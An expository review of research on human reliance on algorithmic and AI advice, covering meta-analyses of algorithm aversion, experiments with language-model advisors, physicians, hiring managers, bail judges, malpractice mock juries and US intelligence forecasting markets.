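*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people in two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI. On average, people slightly preferred humans to AI (Cohen's d = −0.21), though many individuals would not share that preference. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual responses vary. At −0.21, the average response to AI would be more favorable than about 42% of responses to the human alternative.

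An average this close to zero can hide preferences in both directions. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, proposes that people consider whether the AI is more capable than a human and whether the decision calls for treating someone as an individual. When people thought the AI was more capable and saw no need for personal treatment, they preferred the AI (d = 0.27). Otherwise, they preferred the human (d = −0.50). This fits doctors' complaints that alerts ignore the patient's circumstances.

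The two reviews disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots and other embodied AI, whereas the other review found more appreciation for robots than for intangible algorithms. Both reviews combine what people say about AI with what they do. Another meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, separates these. People generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only judged its content. The preference for humans was also weaker when the decision mattered less to them personally. People may therefore praise an AI's advice in a survey but hesitate to act on it.

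*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23, about as large as the average aversion that Zehnle and colleagues found. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. Promising approaches include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective. Neither helps people judge whether the algorithm is right in a particular case, so both could also lead them to accept more of its mistakes.

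### Pension advice from language models

Most of this research used simple statistical models or imaginary AI systems, but Choi and colleagues tested advice written by real language models. In spring 2024 they asked 400 South Korean employees, who all bore the investment risk in their workplace pensions, to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. The employees then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their choice. Their bonus depended on how the portfolio performed.

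Each person saw one of two recommendations, chosen at random. GPT-4 Turbo had produced an aggressive portfolio and GPT-4o a more cautious one, from the same information. The researchers scored every final portfolio on a scale where the cautious recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. The two groups' averages would have differed by 1 if everyone had followed the advice, and by about 0 if everyone had ignored it. They differed by 0.37. For particular features of the portfolios, such as expected return and the share in risky products, between 28% and 40% of the difference between the recommendations carried over to people's final portfolios.

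About four in five participants changed their portfolio. Of these, 95% moved it in the direction advised, typically by about half the recommended amount. A short written rationale made no detectable difference.

Following this advice only partway may have been reasonable, because no single portfolio was correct and people know better than a chatbot how much risk they can stand. The advice changed how much risk people took, but the researchers detected no change in expected return per unit of risk. Two savers with the same information could therefore end up taking different amounts of risk because they had consulted different models. The experiment can't show whether people would have followed a human adviser more closely, because nobody received human advice.

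### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people find out immediately whether advice was good, and when they never find out. University students answered 30 two-option questions about science, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, which was in fact GPT-4.5. It argued for answers that the researchers had assigned to it. For each student, the advisor was always right, right half of the time or always wrong in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, on a question the student had been unsure about.

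Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment but not in another. The table shows how many adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The advisor's record made a difference only when people received feedback. They then became more sceptical of a bad advisor, but most still followed one that had just been wrong four times in a row.

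In a further experiment with 420 students, the advisor used the fifth conversation to argue against a correct answer that the student was about 95% confident in. Among students who had received feedback, 67% gave up the correct answer if the advisor had been right before, and 21% did if it had been wrong. Without feedback, 38% gave it up after a advisor that had been right and 48% after one that had been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback therefore helped students resist an advisor with a bad record, but it also made them easier to mislead when the record was good. A message that only stated the assigned answer, with no conversation, changed the minds of 17% of students on average, compared with 42% for conversations.

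The last experiment compared advice from GPT-5 with advice from other participants. In the first conversation, people who disagreed with their advisor adopted the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. In the fifth conversation, after feedback, they adopted the model's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right, but only 55% of the time if it had been right half of the time. For human advisors with the same records, the figures were 51% and 45%. This resembles the result from 2015, because a poor record reduced the model's influence much more than the human's. Yet a model that had been wrong half of the time was about as persuasive as a person who had always been right.

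The comparison does not separate attitudes to AI from the quality of the arguments. The researchers did not tell participants who the advisors were, and about half of the people who talked to a human thought they were talking to an AI. The model's messages were about four times as long as the humans'. The human advisors were not experts, and often had to defend an answer they had rejected. A knowledgeable human might have done much better.

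### Doctors and a wrong classification

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) used less obvious feedback, from which physicians could work out for themselves that an AI was wrong. In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

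The labels were unrelated to the drug's effectiveness. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But the physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' own decisions made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the rest, only because more of them got an effective drug. To detect this, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

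In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

These results do not show a special trust in AI. An earlier experiment by the same team found the same pattern among internet users without presenting the labels as the work of an AI. In the first experiment with physicians, their opinion of the AI's reliability did not predict how they used the drug. Following the labels was a reasonable way to start, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to suspect an error. Their ratings after 60 patients are harder to excuse. Physicians in ordinary practice would have other information about their patients, but they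 would also find it harder to learn whether a treatment works, since they rarely see what would have happened without it.

### Which reliability information helps

If people can't work out an AI's reliability from experience, its makers could tell them. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to do this. In the study, 272 people in the United States judged from a few personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 people and learned after every case whether the answer was correct. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases, or 80%.

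| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after learning that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Overall accuracy is of little help because it is the same for every case, so a participant who knows that the AI is wrong one time in five still can't tell which predictions are wrong. The AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar people vary from case to case, so they give participants a reason to accept one prediction and question another.

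This information can also mislead. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that the figures gave fair warning in half of them and false reassurance in the other half. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the AI's confidence had about 40% lower odds of following an error that came with a warning, but 2.8 times the odds of following a falsely reassuring one. For those who saw the AI's accuracy on similar people, the corresponding odds were about 45% lower and 1.9 times as high. Whether such figures help in practice therefore depends on how often an AI's errors come with reassuring figures.

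*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article by some of the same researchers, recommends that medical AI show its accuracy on similar past cases, and calls this information especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results don't support that description, because in those cases people did worse with the information than without it. People who saw it did follow fewer confident errors than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference could be due to chance. The participants were also lay people guessing incomes, so the recommendation still needs to be tested with physicians.

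Describing to users the kinds of cases an AI gets wrong may also help. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that such descriptions helped people override the AI's systematic errors and led them to rely on it more in the remaining cases. The descriptions did not help in a task where people were already about 90% accurate and could spot the errors themselves. A drug alert could similarly show the doctor how often reviewers had found alerts of that type relevant for similar patients.

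### An assistant that sometimes gives no advice

An AI can also convey something about its reliability by declining to answer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, with advice written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. About half used an assistant that gave advice every time. The others learned that their assistant would give advice only when it was likely to be useful, and on two of the middle four decisions it displayed "No advice available." On the last two decisions, both assistants gave advice by the same rules.

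The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, acceptance of the final advice was 38.2% with the assistant that always advised and 53.3% with the selective one. Among everyone else, it was 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts seem to have found it tiring to keep weighing recommendations against their own judgement. When the assistant always advised, they accepted less of its advice as the experiment went on, although none of it was wrong. Ancker and colleagues found a similar pattern with reminders in the New York clinics.

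The selective assistant was silent at random, so its advice was no better than the other's. But the experiment changed more than the amount of advice, because on the two decisions where the selective assistant was silent, the other recommended a second good option, even to people who had already chosen a good one. Experts may have tired of these unnecessary corrections, in which case an assistant could agree with a good choice instead of staying silent. Higher acceptance also didn't always mean better decisions, since each decision had two good options and switching from one to the other gained nothing. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that the selective assistant made self-rated experts more likely to accept advice that improved their decision.

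### Whether people still distrust algorithms

Users in 2026 do not generally distrust algorithms. The average preference for humans was small to begin with, and Zehnle and colleagues found that it had shrunk to almost nothing in the most recent years of their data. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, so artificial experiments may have exaggerated it. *From Tools to Agents*, another meta-analysis, also reports a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, people trusted the language model from the start and lost trust only when they had proof of its errors.

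Distrust persists mainly among people who consider themselves experts or have watched the system fail, and in decisions that seem to call for personal treatment. Hospital doctors facing drug alerts often meet all three conditions, which may be why they behave so differently from students using a chatbot.

More generally, people are poor at matching their reliance on advice to its quality. They give too little weight to good advice from any source, and without clear feedback they keep following bad advice. So when someone rejects an AI advisor's correct recommendation, the advisor can't assume that the person dislikes machines, and persuading people to trust AI more would make some of their decisions worse.

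## People who overrule predictions at work

People at work often have relevant information that the algorithm lacks, unlike participants in most laboratory experiments on advice. A recruiter has met the applicant, and a judge may have read a note about the defendant's mental health that the risk score leaves out. Such private information is the best reason to let people overrule predictions. Someone who has both the prediction and an extra fact can do at least as well as the prediction alone, because she can follow it whenever the fact doesn't matter. If she overrules it only when she knows something important, she will improve decisions on average.

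Some evidence supports this argument. In the Seoul emergency department, nearly all the overrides were right for the patient. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) cites research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals picked up signs of quality that did not show in the applicants' CVs. Other researchers have found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

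But the argument holds only if people can tell when their extra information matters and want the same result as their employer. Studies of hiring and bail have tested both conditions.

### Hiring managers and a job test

Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. New workers spent their first several weeks in paid training, and half left within 99 days, so the firms badly wanted people who would stay. The firms introduced an online test of skills, personality and fit for the job, and an algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red score. Managers saw the scores and were encouraged to use them, but they could still hire whomever they liked.

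The test contained useful information. The firms introduced it at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues counted exceptions to see what happened when managers went against the test. An exception is a pair of applicants in which the manager hired the one with the worse test colour but not the other. Suppose two green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires both yellows has made four exceptions, the maximum, while a manager who hires one of each has made one, for an exception rate of 1/4. The average rate was 22% across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants.

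Managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with workers staying about 6% less time. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from introducing the test. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

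Some managers in this comparison may have had unusually weak green applicants and been right to pass them over. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

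The managers might have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and they found no sign that exceptions raised it. Another problem is harder to rule out, because the researchers could not see job offers. If every green applicant turned a job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would seem to have made an exception. The results did hold in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less often.

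The study shows that managers made too many exceptions, or the wrong ones, though some exceptions may have been right. The test also had an advantage in this setting because the work was simple and solitary, and the managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their errors. A manager choosing a colleague for a complicated job may know much more that a questionnaire would miss.

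### Bail judges and unseen outcomes

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age, criminal record and current charges, and recommended detention for the riskiest 16%. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

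By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended. That gives researchers a clear standard for a good decision, which few jobs offer. A judge could still override the algorithm for two quite different reasons, though. She might think it had misjudged a defendant, or she might accept its ranking of defendants but want to release more of them. Only the first is a disagreement about the prediction. Angelova and colleagues isolated it by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

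effect of discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

If a judge releases 80% of defendants, her decisions are compared with releasing the 80% who have the lowest risk scores. A positive result means her overrides made the decisions less accurate.

The second rate is hard to find because misconduct can be observed only in defendants who go free. If the algorithm would have released 20 people whom a judge detained, nobody knows how many of them would have missed court or committed a crime. The rate for released defendants with the same scores can't be assumed to apply, because the judge may have detained these 20 for a good reason that the scores don't reflect. Hiring has the same selection problem, since a firm never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, and the passed-over applicants who got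 jobs later give only a partial view.

The missing outcomes can decide the result. If none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. If all of them would have, none did. (Neither assumption is realistic.)

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using how the court assigned cases. Judges worked in shifts, and which judge a defendant got within a time slot was close to random, so the judges saw similar mixes of people. Some judges released almost everyone below a certain risk score, which left few outcomes hidden. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants that judge released, then extended a line through the points to 100%. They estimated that, if released, 14.7% of all defendants would misbehave, as would 13.8% of those the algorithm recommended releasing. They repeated this at other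 risk scores to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every judge's release rate.

### The few judges who beat the algorithm

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

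The finding about the algorithm is more certain than the one about chance. The 90% figure for the algorithm has a standard error of 6 points, and the result barely changed when the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society. The 69% figure for chance has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

The researchers also point out that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%, but the total number who misbehave would rise. Of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, and about 132 of those missed court or were arrested. If the court released all 1,000, about 147 would. That is about 15 more people, in exchange for keeping 170 out of jail. A risk score can't settle whether that is a good exchange.

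The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Experience, politics and having a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the better group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. Skill seems to have been fairly stable, because a judge's results in the first half of the cases predicted their results in the second half.

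The two groups of judges seem to differ in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model's version of their decisions, so their additional information was helping. The other judges did worse than the model's version of theirs, which suggests that their additional information was mostly noise. They gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after a different defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, and this did not detectably reduce misconduct.

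In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the others said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. These explanations are tentative because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to assign each judge to a group with confidence.

The bail study is also a limited test of the argument for letting people overrule predictions. These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The report included information the algorithm ignored, such as a pretrial officer's warning that the defendant had threatened a witness. But the judges rarely learned anything by talking to the defendant, so the study is weak evidence about a nurse who overrules a prediction after examining a patient.

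These findings also don't show that risk scores beat judges everywhere. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which describes a randomised trial of another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, reports that the tool tended to be harsher than the judges when they disagreed. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, the tool's recommendations also misclassified more defendants than the judges did. Part of the gap may come from the tool's threshold for recommending cash bail, because a tool that recommends it more often will do so for more people who would have behaved well. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by holding the release rate fixed. *Man and machine* also cites the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk, a much more modest claim than 90%.

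An employer might want to let the best tenth of decision makers override the algorithm freely and require the rest to follow it. Identifying that tenth takes hundreds of cases per person and a solution to the selection problem. The employer could not identify them by their override rates, since both groups overrode about equally often.

### Averaging at a fixed rate

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, and keep the weights about the same whether or not they know something useful. They could make better use of private information by following the algorithm closely when they know nothing extra and departing from it when they do.

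Suppose a shop manager forecasts weekly sales of bottled water by averaging her own estimate with an algorithm's. Her own estimates are usually about 20 bottles too high. One week, she knows that a street festival will add 60 sales, but the algorithm has no information about festivals.

| | Ordinary week | Festival week |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 120 | 180 |
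| Average of the two | 110 | 140 |
| Actual sales | 100 | 160 |

In the ordinary week, she adjusts a perfect forecast for no reason and orders 10 bottles too many. In the festival week, she has an excellent reason to adjust the forecast but doesn't adjust it enough, and ends up 20 bottles short. No other fixed weight would get both weeks right. To order correctly for the festival week, she would have to give her own forecast a weight of 0.75, which would make the ordinary week's order 15 bottles too high.

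So she relies too little on the algorithm in one week and too much in the other, even though her average weight of advice, 0.5, would look sensible.

In an online experiment where people forecast demand for 20 products, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that averaging one's own forecast with the algorithm's raised prediction errors by between 20% and 61%. Telling people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them, cut errors by 25%. This let them see which of their own facts were already in the forecast. In another experiment, the researchers steered people to stop averaging and use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and errors fell by 34%.

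*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes a second remedy, which is to ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for what they know, instead of asking for their own forecast. The shop manager would answer "nothing" in the ordinary week and "add 60" in the festival week, and both orders would be right. Her habit of guessing 20 too high would not affect either order. Real people would still misjudge the size of the festival, but they would no longer add their errors about everything else to the forecast.

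A related problem arises when the manager and the algorithm rely on the same facts. If she raises her forecast because of hot weather, and the algorithm has already done the same, she may take its high figure as independent confirmation. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this kind of mistake correlation neglect. In their model, the benefit of an AI's advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

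People may also stick to their own forecasts because they overrate them. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded weakly to AI predictions more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they had too little confidence in the AI (algorithm aversion). They recommend letting the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and leaving the uncertain ones to people. This works if the AI's confidence reflects everything that matters. In the shop, the algorithm would be just as confident in the festival week as in any other, so the manager might never see the one forecast she needed to correct.

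### The legal risk of disagreeing with an AI

A person can judge the evidence correctly and still follow advice she thinks is wrong, because disagreeing could have worse consequences for her. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, describes experiments with mock juries that suggest doctors face this problem.

The main study appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes its design. More than 1,300 members of the public read about hypothetical lawsuits in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality on a scan and the patient had come to harm. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI had either found the problem or missed it too,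 and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. Participants then decided whether the radiologist was liable. The table shows results for the brain bleed.

| What the mock jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

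In the chest case, 79% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality. Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they had data on the AI's errors. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, suspects that without those data, people assume the AI is always right.

In these cases, the AI that disagreed with the radiologist was correct. Jurors don't hear about the warnings a radiologist was right to reject, which is a problem even if it may seem fair to blame a doctor more for ignoring a correct one. If a radiologist rejects 50 false alarms and one true one, the jury hears only about the mistake. Telling jurors the error rates helps because they can then take into account the false alarms that never led to a lawsuit.

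Legal scholars had once worried that doctors would hesitate to follow an AI that recommended something unusual, because malpractice law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

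Each participant read one of four versions of a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. She came to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, US adults rated a doctor's decision to accept it at 5.45 and to reject it at 4.74. German physicians gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it were rated about the same in every group; among US adults the ratings were 5.16 and 5.03. So the penalty falls on doctors who reject an AI that recommends what most doctors would do anyway. Even those doctors scored above the midpoint of the scale, and a survey rating carries much less weight than a court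 verdict.

A simple calculation shows how such exposure could change decisions. Suppose a radiologist believes that an AI's warning has a probability *p* of being right. Following it costs her *f*, in time and trouble, and overriding it costs her *L* if the AI turns out to be right. If she considers only her own costs, she will override when

*p* × *L* < *f*, or *p* < *f*/*L*

Suppose that without any AI on record, she would dismiss a suspicion with less than a 4% chance of being right. If the AI's warning raises her chance of losing a lawsuit from 56% to 73%, and *L* rises in proportion, *L* grows by about 30% and she will dismiss only warnings with less than about a 3.1% chance of being right. When the chance is between 3.1% and 4%, she now orders a scan that she thinks the patient doesn't need, although neither the patient's risk nor her own reading of the image has changed. Bernstein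 calls this defensive medicine and warns that it raises costs and makes patients anxious.

The pressure can also be useful, because a doctor who carelessly dismisses warnings may look again if she could be sued. Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce doctors' legal risk, if they have the time. The American Medical Association wants new laws that would protect clinicians when AI products harm patients and require AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform.

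None of these experiments observed doctors changing what they do, but evidence from bail courts suggests that professionals respond to this kind of pressure. The economist Alex Albright studied a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks mistakes may have harmed judges less when they had a recommendation, because they could share the blame with the algorithm if a released defendant committed a crime.

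*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. The algorithm and the kinds of defendants stayed the same throughout, so the judges probably followed its advice more often because of the election, not because they thought better of the algorithm. If a hospital's doctors start accepting more of an AI's warnings, the hospital should check whether they find the warnings more convincing or are afraid to disagree on the record.

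## Forecasts that governments did not act on

Governments pay for forecasts of wars, epidemics and famines, but officials often don't act on them, even when they are good. US intelligence agencies paid for better forecasting methods and then hardly used them. Donors received warnings about Somalia for eleven months before the UN declared a famine there in July 2011, and much of their money came only afterwards. Fear of blame can push radiologists to follow an AI, as research with mock jurors suggests, but it can also push officials to do nothing, because an official who acts on a forecast has to defend the decision if the event never comes.

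### A market and a tournament

In 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began supporting two ways to combine many people's forecasts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, describe what happened to them.

One was a prediction market on the agencies' classified network, where people traded options that paid out if an event happened. When an option that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date trades at 60 cents, the traders as a group think a test has about a 60% chance. The analysts traded in points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts.

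The other was a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), in which members of the public forecast world events between 2011 and 2015. They took part in prediction polls, where people state a probability. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* explains that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of five competing research teams. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, won. It trained its forecasters to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened), put them into groups, and gave more weight to those with the best records, whom it called superforecasters.

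The team's algorithm also pushed the average forecast away from 50%. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, it turned an average of 80% into 95%, and 30% into 15%. Each forecaster has only some of the available evidence, so the average tends to be too cautious.

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Moving from 80% to 95% lowers the score to almost zero when the event happens but raises it to about 0.90 when it doesn't. The change improves the average score only if events forecast at 80% happen more than 87.5% of the time, so the adjustment helps only a group that is too cautious.

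### How much better the forecasts were

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) explains why the evidence is weaker than the best-known claim about the tournament, which is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% even though the analysts had access to secret information. The figure comes from comparing the analysts' market with the Good Judgment Project's most accurate method, which didn't use superforecasters alone. Researchers picked that method after seeing the results, although several others did almost as well. When the project's forecasters traded in their own market, they were about as accurate as the analysts. A plain average of their forecasts was notably worse.

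Much of the 30% therefore came from a better way of combining forecasts, which the agencies could have applied to their own analysts. Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues (2021), in *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future*, write that forecasters using only public sources outperformed intelligence analysts on the same questions. That is true of the best method but not of the forecasters in general. (Horowitz worked on the winning project, as the article discloses.)

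Researchers separately compared the internal market with the agencies' written reports. They turned 99 forecasts from 41 reports into questions for the market. The reports described likelihood in words, so experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market gave a probability of 70% to what happened, while the reports gave it 58%. The market had newer information, but when the analysts also took later events into account, the reports' average rose to only 61%.

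Mandel (2019) disputes this result in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*. Five people read the reports and drew forecasts from them, and the better forecasters among them drew more accurate ones, with a correlation of 0.98. The comparison may therefore have reflected the readers' forecasting skill as much as the reports' accuracy.

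The reports were hard to interpret. For 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, readers' estimates of the probability a report implied differed by at least 50 percentage points. Ciocca and colleagues give the Bay of Pigs invasion as a famous example of the damage this can do. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba had a 30% chance of success, but the report to President Kennedy described this as "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement.

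The market's numbers were clearer but not very reliable. Of 15 events that it rated between 60% and 80% likely, only four happened, though the sample is small and the questions seem to have been hard. The market's forecasts were probably the best available on these questions, but a cautious official had reason not to rely on them alone.

### Forecasts without an owner

Hardly any of the market's forecasts reached decision-makers. One of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that analysts cited the market in 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime, or about two a year. None of the 25 knew of any attempt to use forecasts from the prediction polls in a finished report, though the agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training material.

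The market also had no agency to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took charge of it and later handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not their job because the organisation exists to do research. Funding ran out in 2020. The market was one of about a dozen forecasting programmes that US defence and intelligence research agencies started between 2008 and 2018. Ciocca and colleagues write that nearly all of them ended during the first Trump administration, some because they had finished their work and others because they lost support.

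Neither article describes a decision that changed because of one of these forecasts. One programme got credit for predicting protests in Brazil in 2013 and Venezuela in 2014, but that doesn't show that anyone used the predictions. Classified records may contain examples, but one interviewee's advice suggests that such examples were not well known. He advised supporters of forecasting to look for a few stories in which a forecast had affected a senior official's decision, because these would persuade analysts better than any study of accuracy.

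Samotin and colleagues sorted the interviewees' answers by the obstacles they mentioned.

| Obstacle | Interviewees (of 25) | Typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 14 | Decision makers don't see what to do with a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 12 | Few people know the forecasts' track record |
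| Difficulty of use | 2 | Analysts have no time to try new tools |
| Lack of transparency | 2 | People distrust a method they can't follow |

The third row includes people who did not know that the market worked. One former analyst had assumed it was a pastime for bored colleagues and said, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all." Better evidence of its accuracy might have been enough to persuade him to use it.

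These counts are weaker evidence about causes than they look. The researchers mainly asked how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, so interviewees mostly proposed remedies, from which the researchers inferred what had gone wrong. The researchers also chose interviewees with links to forecasting projects. Because so few analysts had used the forecasts in their work, few had reason to complain that the forecasts were hard to use.

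Many interviewees thought one powerful supporter could solve several of these problems. If a senior official asked to see the crowd's estimate in every report, analysts would have a reason to include it. Fifteen of the 25 also favoured requiring analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others predicted that analysts would treat this as a formality.

The hospital trials support both views. Asking doctors for a reason worked for antibiotics, where colleagues could read the reason, but not for warfarin. An analyst's explanation would appear in a report that superiors read, so the analyst's situation is more like that of the doctors in the antibiotic trial.

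### British forecasts that managers did use

*Forecasting in government to achieve value for money* (2014), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, deals mainly with forecasts of what government departments will spend. Only 39% of the 93 analysts who answered this part of its survey thought that senior managers used forecasts effectively. About a quarter of analysts said that pressure to support a decision already made hindered good forecasting.

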